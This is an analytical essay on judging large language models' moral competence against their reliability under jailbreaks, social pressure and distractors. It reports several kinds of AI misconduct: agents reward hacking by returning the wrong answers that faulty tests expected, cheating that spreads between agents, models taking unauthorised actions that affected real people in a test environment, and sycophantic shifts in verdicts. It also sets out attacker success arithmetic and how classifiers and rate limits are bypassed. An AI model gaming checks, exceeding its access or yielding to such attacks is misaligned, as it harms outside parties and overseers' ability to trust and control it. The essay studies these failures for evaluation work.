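Failures and successes can differ greatly in how much they reveal about competence. In a hypothetical example, a model without moral competence might give in to a certain attack 95% of the time, while a competent model might give in 60% of the time.

| | Gives way | Holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Model without competence | 95% | 5% |
| Competent model | 60% | 40% |
| What the result favours | "Missing", by 1.6 to 1 | "Competent", by 8 to 1 |

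The bottom row gives the ratio of each result's probabilities on the two hypotheses, which is about 1.6 (95 divided by 60) for giving way and 8 (40 divided by 5) for holding firm. If the model gave way once, an observer who began with even odds would put the probability that competence is missing at 61%. If it instead held firm once, the observer would put the probability that competence is present at 89%. Giving way to five independent attacks would favour "missing" by about 10 to 1, but five rewordings of one attack would count for much less because they are not independent.

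Rote training can make a model's resistance to an attack useless as evidence of moral competence. Suppose a developer trains the model without moral competence to refuse anything that resembles a request for a deceptive letter, and it now gives way only 60% of the time. The competent model gives way equally often under this attack, so neither result favours either hypothesis. With still more training, the model without competence might give way only 30% of the time. Holding firm would then favour the hypothesis that competence is missing by 1.75 to 1 (70% against 40%). The high refusal rates in *Blind Refusal* suggest that this is a practical concern.

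Testers can restore some of the lost evidence by adding a request that a good adviser would grant. For example, a woman might ask for a letter containing a false story so that she can get her passport back from a violent partner. A model that refuses by rote would probably refuse both her and the nephew, but a competent one should help only her. Pattison and colleagues' control cases provide a similar contrast. No model helped both often in the deserving cases and rarely in the others, although Gemini and Claude came closest. Grok-4's willingness to help is less impressive because it also helped with a third of the requests to break fair rules.

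The two sides disagree mainly about the 60% figure, the chance that a competent model would give way. If that chance were only 10%, a single failure would favour "missing" by 9.5 to 1. Millière would presumably choose a low figure, because he thinks deliberation protects people fairly well. Someone impressed by Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many ordinary people obeyed an instruction to hurt a stranger, might choose a high one.

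### Whether any failure can be excused

Anyone who can set that figure as high as they like can excuse every failure. The claim that a model is competent would then be compatible with anything the model did, and no experiment could test it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental capacities to language models, but they hold that a capacity can survive a failure only if something else explains the failure better than the capacity's absence does.

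A student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's might know arithmetic and be nervous with strangers. It is more likely that he has memorised the tutor's questions, since that explains his good results as well as his bad ones. There is a better case for a blocked ability when a model miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". Models receive text in fragments that are often longer than a letter, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. This explanation is credible because people knew how models receive text independently of the mistake, and because it predicts trouble with other spelling tasks.

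Millière and Rathkopf offer a further test, which counts a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that play no role in the system's successes. Researchers can't easily apply this to a jailbreak without looking inside the model, but they can remove the supposed obstacle while keeping the rest of the attack in place. Stopping the attack altogether would show less, because a model with only rote refusals would also behave well then. If the cipher was the problem, the model should refuse when the nephew sends the same message, with the same pretext, in plain English. If a habit of helping was the problem, weakening that habit should restore the refusal of the nephew's letter without making the model refuse the woman who needs her passport.

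Some failures are hard to attribute to blocked competence. Libert and colleagues report that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved violation rates by up to 48 percentage points. Randomness could plausibly interfere with competence, but they held temperature fixed in their main experiment, where rewording alone produced shifts of up to 99 points. Nobody has identified an obstacle present in one ordinary wording but not in another. Either choice was defensible in these cases, which weakens the result, but a shift that large still suggests that the models had no settled way of deciding them.

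### Whether steadfastness belongs to moral competence

The comparison with grammar may be misleading. No rule of grammar requires a good memory, but morality requires people to resist bribes, flattery and bullying, so it seems odd to treat weakness against them as an external obstacle to moral competence.

Definitions of moral competence differ on whether it includes stability. Libert and colleagues count stability as one of four components, then multiply the four together and take the fourth root, so a model with no stability scores zero however well it does on the rest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and produce appropriate judgments. This definition doesn't include acting on those judgments under pressure.

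Lazar's division between analytical and practical competence settles much of this. Analytical competence doesn't require steadfastness. A corrupt judge may understand the law perfectly, and may need to in order to disguise a bad ruling. But practical competence does require steadfastness, because a disposition that lasts only until somebody objects is hardly a disposition to act on reasons. Lazar says that moving from knowing to doing requires coherence between what an agent represents and how it is disposed to act. A model without this coherence is missing something, even if its analysis is excellent.

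Not every successful attack counts against practical competence. Someone who signs a false statement for £50 shows that he is dishonest, but someone who signs it after a stranger drugs him does not. The money gives him a bad reason to lie, and such reasons have little effect on an honest person. The drug gives him no reason to lie. It hides his disposition, as foam around a glass hides its fragility, while the bribe reveals it, as dropping the glass on a stone floor would.

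Attacking a model with a cipher or a string of meaningless characters is more like drugging a person, since it gives the model no reason to comply. A model that fails under such an attack may have a practical competence that the attack has masked. An invented purpose, a claim of authority or a user's hurt feelings work more like a bribe. If a model gives way to one of these but can explain when asked that the reason was bad, its analytical competence is intact and its practical competence is weak rather than blocked.

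## The view that reliability matters more than hidden competence

The aunt loses her £2,000 whether the model that wrote the nephew's letter had no moral competence or had some that the attack masked. Someone mainly concerned with safety can therefore set aside the dispute over which is true. On this view, reliability under pressure is what matters, because harm depends on what a system actually does.

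Moral competence that a model shows only under good conditions doesn't protect people from attackers, because attackers choose the conditions. An examiner who wants to find out what a nervous student knows can let him retake the test in a quieter room. An attacker picks the conditions under which the model does worst and can try as often as he likes. Such competence still has some value, since most users aren't attackers and a model that judges well in ordinary conversation gives them better advice.

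### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to break a model succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The model withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that gives way once in a thousand attempts is still vulnerable to an attacker who can write a program to send them. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 50% after 693 attempts, 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1,000), and 95% after about 3,000.

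Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose there are fifty kinds of attack, one of which works 5% of the time while the other forty-nine never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and uses it 1,000 times has only about a 2% chance of success, because he has probably picked a kind that never works. If he tries each kind 20 times instead, his chance is 64%, almost the same as with independent attempts. Correlation therefore protects a model almost exclusively against attackers who keep using the same kind of attack.

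Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, in which case the formula understates the danger. And once someone publishes a successful attack, anyone who copies it has a high chance of success until the developer blocks it.

How much this matters depends on the harm. A single success may be enough to cause serious harm if the output is a recipe for a weapon. The harm from letters like the nephew's grows with the number of letters. If a thousand users each make one attempt at p = 0.001, they will get one letter in total on average, whether or not their attempts are correlated.

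### A thoughtful model and a rote one

Consider two hypothetical models. A thoughtful model understands why it is wrong to deceive the aunt, but gives in to 5% of attacks. A rote model has been drilled to refuse anything that looks like fraud, and gives in to 0.1%. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Independent attempts | Thoughtful model | Rote model |
|---|---|---|
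| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A persistent attacker can get past either model, but getting past the rote one takes about 50 times as much work. A company that cared only about preventing fraudulent letters should choose the rote model. The thoughtful model would probably be better at helping the woman who needs a false story to get her passport back. That is a good reason to prefer it for other work, but it doesn't help the people deceived by the extra fraudulent letters.

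This comparison assumes that the 0.1% figure will last. The developer measured it on known attacks and probably trained the model on similar ones. Suppose the rote model gives way 60% of the time to new kinds of attack, while the thoughtful model still gives way only 5% of the time because it responds to the harm and not the wording. The thoughtful model then fails less often overall once new kinds make up more than about 8% of all attacks.

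The threshold may not matter in practice, because an attacker who has found the new kind of attack will use it every time, and the rote model will then fail 60% of the time. Hidden competence looked useless because attackers choose the conditions, but that also makes a good score on known attacks much less reassuring.

### Competence as evidence of reliability

Haas and colleagues defend testing for competence on similar grounds. According to the UAB Reporter, they wrote that proof of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, they also argue that assessing competence is critical for predicting how models will behave. A system with millions of users will meet situations that no tester imagined, and its record on familiar tests gives little guidance about them. Knowing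 that the model responds to morally relevant considerations helps more, because harm and deception also occur in new cases.

This defence accepts the main premise of the reliability view. It values competence as evidence that a system will behave well, so its strength depends on what other evidence is available. The obvious alternative is to test behaviour directly, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing less than one failure in a million takes about three million. The tests also have to resemble the attacks the model will face.

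OpenAI has tried to predict its models' behaviour before release by simulating their deployment. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the simulation covered about 1.3 million conversations and could not detect behaviour that occurred in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled 200 million messages a day, behaviour at that rate would appear about 1,000 times a day. Simulations also cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

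Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had given a similar warning in March when it reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The problem affects tests of competence as much as tests of reliability.

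Direct testing therefore leaves a gap that knowledge of a model's competence could help to fill. Analytical competence can't fill it, because models that analyse cases well still give way under pressure. Practical competence could, but researchers usually establish it by checking whether a model acts well under many kinds of pressure, which is a test of reliability. Haas and colleagues are probably right that competence would be excellent evidence of reliability. But unless researchers learn to detect competence inside a model, establishing it will take at least as much work as measuring reliability.

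### Safeguards outside the model

A user deals with a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. A bank that hires honest cashiers still puts a time lock on its safe. The lock can't recognize theft, but it stops a robber who has persuaded the cashier to help.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two share whatever moral competence the model has, so if Fable is more reliable at withholding dangerous help in those fields, the safeguards are the reason.

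Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse and stop the main model from responding. A classifier only needs to recognise a request for a cyberattack, even if it can't explain why the attack is wrong. Companies can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after ten flagged requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 1% chance with each account. Both protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because an attacker can then run the model on his own computers, without classifiers and as often as he likes.

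Reported results for these safeguards are favourable but limited in scope. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". If the classifier let through 1% of attempts and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how the classifier handles techniques that its makers don't know about.

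In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Fable 5.1, the document that sets out the model's tests and safeguards, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This finding covers more techniques than the July figure, but it isn't a rate, and its value depends on how hard people looked and what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak.

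In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out a weakness in the tests described in the Fable 5.1 card. Every successful attack got its harmful output from the weaker fallback model, which receives the requests that the safeguards keep from Fable. That may be acceptable if the fallback model can only give much less dangerous help, but an estimate of the system's reliability still has to include every model that might answer.

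Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. According to paddo, the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. This resembles the blind refusals that Pattison and colleagues found, except that here the system around the model is at fault.

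People can also leave safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers against bioweapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month lapse. During that time, preventing misuse depended more on the model's own refusals.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives some idea of what a model may do without such protection. In this cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This is not a jailbreak rate, because nobody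 was trying to corrupt the model. But the result shows why a company shouldn't rely on outside safeguards alone, since only the model's own dispositions remain when those safeguards are missing.

### Low risk from limited capability

A system can also behave acceptably because it isn't able to do much harm. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

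METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

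The review concerns models that act badly without any help from a user, but its reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. A model that can't write working attack software is completely reliable in one sense, because no jailbreak can make it supply any, but that reliability ends when a more capable model replaces it. A low rate of harm is therefore a poor guide to the future unless someone knows what keeps it low, since moral competence and good safeguards might carry over to the next model but inability won't.

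Anthropic's argument relies on both the model's character and elaborate outside safeguards, which the company trusts less when it can't trust the model. In the *Risk Report*, it says its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in every context. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It considers prevention "likely" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts.

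### Failures that spread without an attacker

Pressure can also come from other AI systems. Many companies now run teams of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such agents influence one another. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

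Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see one another's code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer who had tested these agents one at a time would have thought them fairly reliable.

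Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied the behaviour. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The programs had no labels. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

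When each failure raises the chance of the next, the correlation is worse than the kind that hampers a repetitive attacker. Suppose 20 agents each cheat 4% of the time when they have seen only honest work. The chance that at least one cheats is 56%, but on average fewer than one does. If one cheats, the other 19 see its cheating accepted, and 94% of them follow, the system has about 19 failures instead of one. A failure rate measured on isolated agents can therefore greatly understate how often a team will fail.

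The agents may have taken the acceptance as permission rather than ignored the rule. Their written reasoning often cited it as grounds for copying, and permission is relevant to whether a rule still applies. But that doesn't explain why rejected cheats spread too. Vaid's other explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Some of their earlier good behaviour may therefore have come from not having thought of the trick, a small case of the safety through incapacity that METR described.

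Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 4%, though the true limit is probably higher because the cases repeat a small set of problems. The result also may not hold for other Claude models or set-ups. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model and used only programming tasks, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

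Changing the system around the agents greatly changed how often they cheated, even when the model stayed the same. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But a warning was less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was already marked this way, compared with 20% if it had no label. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agents' moral competence.

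### Why the cause still matters

A developer who cares only about reliability still has to decide what to fix, which depends on why the system failed. If Vaid's agents copied cheats because acceptance looked like permission, hidden tests should help, since the system would no longer accept the cheats. If they copied cheats because they learned the method from the record, the developer may also need to remove rejected cheats from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them stops the cheating from spreading.

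Anthropic faced a similar choice after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that it disclosed in July 2026. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

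By the end of August, Anthropic had a different diagnosis, which also covered AISI's test. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These problems need different fixes. Cutting off internet access, which AISI no longer provides by default in such tests, keeps a test from harming outsiders, but it doesn't change the model's willingness to cause harm, which could reappear in any job that requires a connection.

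The same is true of the nephew's letter. If the model didn't understand the harm to the aunt, better training in moral analysis might help. If it understood and complied anyway, more of that training would probably achieve little, and the developer should look at what overrode its judgment. Whether the model is competent therefore matters to safety, even for someone who values competence only as a means to reliability.

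Measuring reliability simply as a refusal to change position is also risky. A model that never changed its position would withstand every jailbreak and every flatterer, but nobody could correct its mistakes by giving it good reasons.

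## Does a model change its moral judgment for reasons or for pressure?

A good adviser changes its mind when it learns something relevant, but not when someone merely insists. Testing whether a model does this requires a control that measures how often its verdicts change without pressure. If the model gives a different answer one time in ten anyway, a change after a user insists may have nothing to do with the insistence.

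### Verdicts that change without pressure

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the most thorough control. It uses 2,939 disputes from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. Each model judged every original post three times, and its majority verdict was the reference. A fifth model then rewrote each post in eleven ways, and the four models made 129,156 judgments of the edited versions.

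Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Persuasive edits inserted a remark that might sway the reader, for example that the narrator's friends had taken his side. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. With a smaller set of posts, the researchers also kept the text unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

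| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one of three runs differed) | 8.3% |
| Surface details | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions move to the system message | 22.5% |
| Model gives free advice, with no request for a verdict | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do no more than chance variation. This is slightly generous to the models, because the 8.3% control counts a post as unstable if any of three runs differed, while an edited post had only one chance to differ. If a model gives its less likely verdict with a small probability p, three runs will disagree about 3p of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority only about p of the time. If the model is evenly split on a post, a new run will differ from the majority two-thirds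 as often as three runs will disagree. A fairer control is therefore between 3% and 6%, and surface edits probably have a small effect of their own.

The persuasive remarks changed the verdict only 3.3 percentage points more often than the surface edits did. So about two-thirds of the changes that followed a persuasive remark might have followed any small edit. Counting all of these changes as yielding to pressure would greatly exaggerate its effect.

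The direction of the changes is more informative, since chance variation should not favor one direction. Models blamed the narrator more often, by 4.3 points, when he mentioned that other people blamed him. But they also blamed him more often, by 1.9 points, when he insisted that he had done nothing wrong. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. When the post ended with him denying any fault instead of asking whether he was at fault, three of the four models switched to blaming him, which isn't sycophancy. The models seem to have treated his confidence as a sign of his character, as people also do, though it doesn't change what happened.

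The effect of point of view is larger but harder to interpret. A first-person post is one party's testimony, whereas a third-person account reads like established fact, so a careful judge might treat the two differently. The rewriting also removed the forum's vocabulary, from which the models may have inferred how its readers usually judge. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, but they could not rule out subtler changes, such as making someone's behaviour seem more or less deliberate.

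Changing the form of the question mattered at least as much as changing most of the story. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to start with a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could simply give advice. Part of the 55% in the table comes from the difficulty of sorting free advice into categories, on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. The researchers also gave the four verdicts equal weight in this smaller set, so it contained an unusually large share of the least stable verdicts, those where both people or neither was at fault. Even so, a model's "moral judgment" on this forum depends partly on how someone asks for it.

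*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* relabelled the options in dilemmas where a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. With the new labels, "(A)" and "(B)", a small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. Its apparent preferences, such as between saving the old and the young, almost entirely reversed.

To check that the models understood the task, the researchers gave them cases with no conflict between values. The models answered accurately however the prompt was worded, so they could evidently follow the instructions and pick the better option when there was one. In the dilemmas, LLaMa2 had no settled preference, so the label determined its answer. This fits Millière's claim that models can't weigh norms against each other, but a person who had no preference and had to choose might also fall back on a habit.

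### Irrelevant stories

An experiment on mood produced much larger shifts. Some psychologists have found that people are more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar weakness in models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Before each moral question, they put a short story about, for example, making breakfast, brushing one's hair or meeting a foul-smelling drunk at a station. The model then had to choose between two options. In 687 of the questions, one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver.

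| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The figures are the average probability that each model gave to the better option. The paper's headline result, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama alone, and a neutral story produced about 20 of those 30 points. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from the added text itself rather than from an unpleasant mood. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, moved by about one point.

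Tennant and colleagues found almost no effect in four frontier models when a simulated user started chatting about something pleasant, such as the weather, in the middle of a dilemma. The average change was below 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kilov and colleagues similarly found that models list much the same moral features with and without distractions.

The choice of models explains much of the conflict between the results. Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested have only three or four billion parameters, and the effect varied greatly even among those three. The design also matters, because Shaw and colleagues' models had to reply at once with a single letter, while Tennant and colleagues let theirs reason and answer at length. In a further test, reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but didn't remove it.

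The stories also addressed the model as "you", and the question asked what "you" would do later. A model could reasonably read this as asking it to predict what someone would do after a bad experience. Qwen sometimes reasoned this way, suggesting that the person might be in a bad mood after living with a messy roommate. The story was relevant to such a prediction, even though it was irrelevant to the moral question.

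The judgments of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, also shifted somewhat after it read a story, though far less than Llama's and on a task that forced it to choose a label. When labeling everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong, it gave "wrong" a probability of 29.0% without a story, 35.5% after a neutral story and 32.8% after an unpleasant one. Mood is again a poor explanation, since the neutral story had the larger effect.

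### The user's view and the order of the reasons

Tennant and colleagues studied what changes a model's recommendations during a conversation by simulating 48,000 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Half of their 200 dilemmas were everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap supplies for a charity event from a shop that sells sweatshop goods. The other half were higher-risk choices that an AI agent might face. In every conversation, the user gave one consideration for the action and one against it, then asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each recommendation from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

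When the user also said which way he was leaning, the recommendations of the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards his view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points, which is most of the way from a firm no to a firm yes. Claude showed no significant effect. In the AI-risk dilemmas, its recommendations seemed to move away from the user's view when he opposed the action, but this could be chance.

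All four models gave more weight to the later consideration when the user put the two in separate messages, but order made little difference when both were in one message. Reversing the order of the messages switched the recommendation between yes and no in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the same considerations across two messages instead of one switched it in 10% to 24%.

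These percentages lack the kind of control that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Tennant and colleagues set the models to be as predictable as possible, but identical requests can still produce different answers, and the researchers could not afford repeated runs. Some of the switches may therefore be chance. But chance can't explain the extra weight on the later consideration, because it would favour the earlier one equally often. That extra weight may be sensible. When a user raises an objection after hearing advice, he usually means that the objection troubles him, and a friend would probably give it extra weight too.

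Tennant and colleagues distinguish a model that changes only its verdict to please the user from one that also adjusts its justification. They call the second failing moral deliberative sycophancy, and it concerns them most. It is harder to detect, because in a real dilemma a model can defend either answer well. Someone who sees only one conversation can't tell whether the model would have defended the opposite answer just as well to a user with the opposite view.

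Another model checked the responses for language that rationalised the user's position. In one flagged response, Gemini told a charity organiser that his time constraints absolved him of "sweatshop guilt". Such language was more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, and in the models whose verdicts shifted more.

This is suggestive but weaker than the evidence about verdicts. If the user says he should buy the supplies and the model honestly agrees, its answer will read like a defence of his position. The flags also appeared when he had stated no view. Comparing the arguments themselves would give stronger evidence, for instance by checking whether a model leaves out a consideration against buying that it raises with an undecided user.

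### New reasons and Claude's resistance

A model that ignored users entirely would pass the tests so far. Tennant and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new considerations meant to change the tested model's mind, and added them to some conversations. Most models responded strongly. When tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself moved by about 0.68 in either direction, roughly five times the largest average shift in response to a user's opinion. Claude moved by up to 0.40 in the everyday dilemmas, less than the others, but it had also ignored the user's opinion, so in these cases it separated reasons from opinions very well.

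In the AI-risk dilemmas, by contrast, Claude's judgment moved by only 0.15 on average when the new consideration favoured the action, and it usually still advised against acting. It did respond to new considerations against acting. Claude may be rigid, treating certain actions as forbidden whatever the reasons, or the reasons for acting may not have been very good.

The reasons given to the models may have been weak. Tennant and colleagues told Gemini to introduce a time limit or a physical constraint, and it often did little more. In one everyday case, the user had discovered that a resort was exploiting local people. He then said that he was leaving in two hours, that armed guards would search his devices, and that he should surely drop the idea of exposing the resort. Claude told him to stay safe, memorise what he had seen and report it from home. It also observed that each of his messages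 had added another constraint to justify doing nothing. This was excellent advice, because the guards are a reason to wait but hardly affect whether he should eventually speak up. A good adviser would therefore change their judgment only slightly.

Tennant and colleagues repeated the test on Claude with a new person whose interests were at stake, which is more clearly a moral consideration. Claude again responded to the new consideration in everyday dilemmas but barely moved towards acting in the AI-risk ones, so the type of reason doesn't explain the whole pattern. Tennant and colleagues also raise the possibility that Claude suspected a test. Its comment about the growing list of constraints would fit that, but the comment would be just as sensible if a real user were trying to manipulate Claude.

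The asymmetry may also be reasonable. Declining to act usually leaves other options open. A manipulator would invent an urgent new reason for an AI agent to do something risky, and the agent often can't check it. But an agent that discounted every such reason would also fail to act in a real emergency. To distinguish caution from rigidity, researchers would need to vary how strong and how well supported the reason is. A cautious model should eventually act as the evidence improves, while a rigid one would keep refusing. Tennant and colleagues didn't rate the strength of their reasons, so the 0.15 can't show whether the asymmetry reflects caution or rigidity.

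### Helpful and misleading nudges

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether models follow social pressure more readily when it points to the right answer. Nine models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The researchers then repeated the questions with a note saying, without giving an argument, that experts or a majority favoured one option. They varied the type and strength of the note, as well as the instructions, and collected 972,000 responses.

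Compliance asymmetry is the rate at which models follow helpful nudges divided by the rate at which they follow misleading ones, so a ratio above 1 means they follow good advice more often than bad. A nudge is helpful if it recommends the right option to a model that first chose the wrong one, and misleading if it recommends the wrong option to a model that first chose the right one.

| Average of nine models | Factual questions | Moral questions |
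|---|---|---|
| Right before any nudge | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Follow a helpful nudge | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Follow a misleading nudge | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Compliance asymmetry | 1.58 | 1.04 |

(The last row averages the nine models' own ratios, and a few very high ones pull up the factual average. Dividing the average rates in the table would give 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones.)

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter pressure by its direction on factual questions but not on moral ones. The factual finding is an average across models that vary widely. GPT-4o's ratio was 3.26, while both Qwen models and one small Llama model had ratios below 1. On moral questions, all nine ratios fell between 0.92 and 1.17.

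### Why the moral ratio may be automatic

The top row of the table suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that the models' initial answers were close to chance. Before any nudge, they chose the "right" moral answer 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and no model scored above 53.4%.

When a question has two options, both kinds of nudge recommend the one the model didn't choose at first. Because the message is the same in either case, the model can abandon right and wrong answers at different rates only if it holds the right ones more firmly. On factual questions it often will, since someone who knows a fact is both more likely to be right and harder to sway. But if the model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, its right and wrong answers are random subsets of the same answers, and it should abandon both equally often.

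For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 moral questions, matches the label on 500 of them, and switches 37% of the time when a note recommends the other option. It will abandon about 185 of its "right" answers and about 185 of its "wrong" ones. Its compliance asymmetry will be 1 regardless of how well it judges advice.

An accuracy of 50% doesn't strictly guarantee this, because a model could change its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. But the factual results support it, because models that barely beat chance show the supposedly moral pattern on facts too. Llama-3.2-1B got 53.0% of the factual questions right and had a ratio of 1.05, and Llama-3.2-3B got 57.8% right and had a ratio of 0.97.

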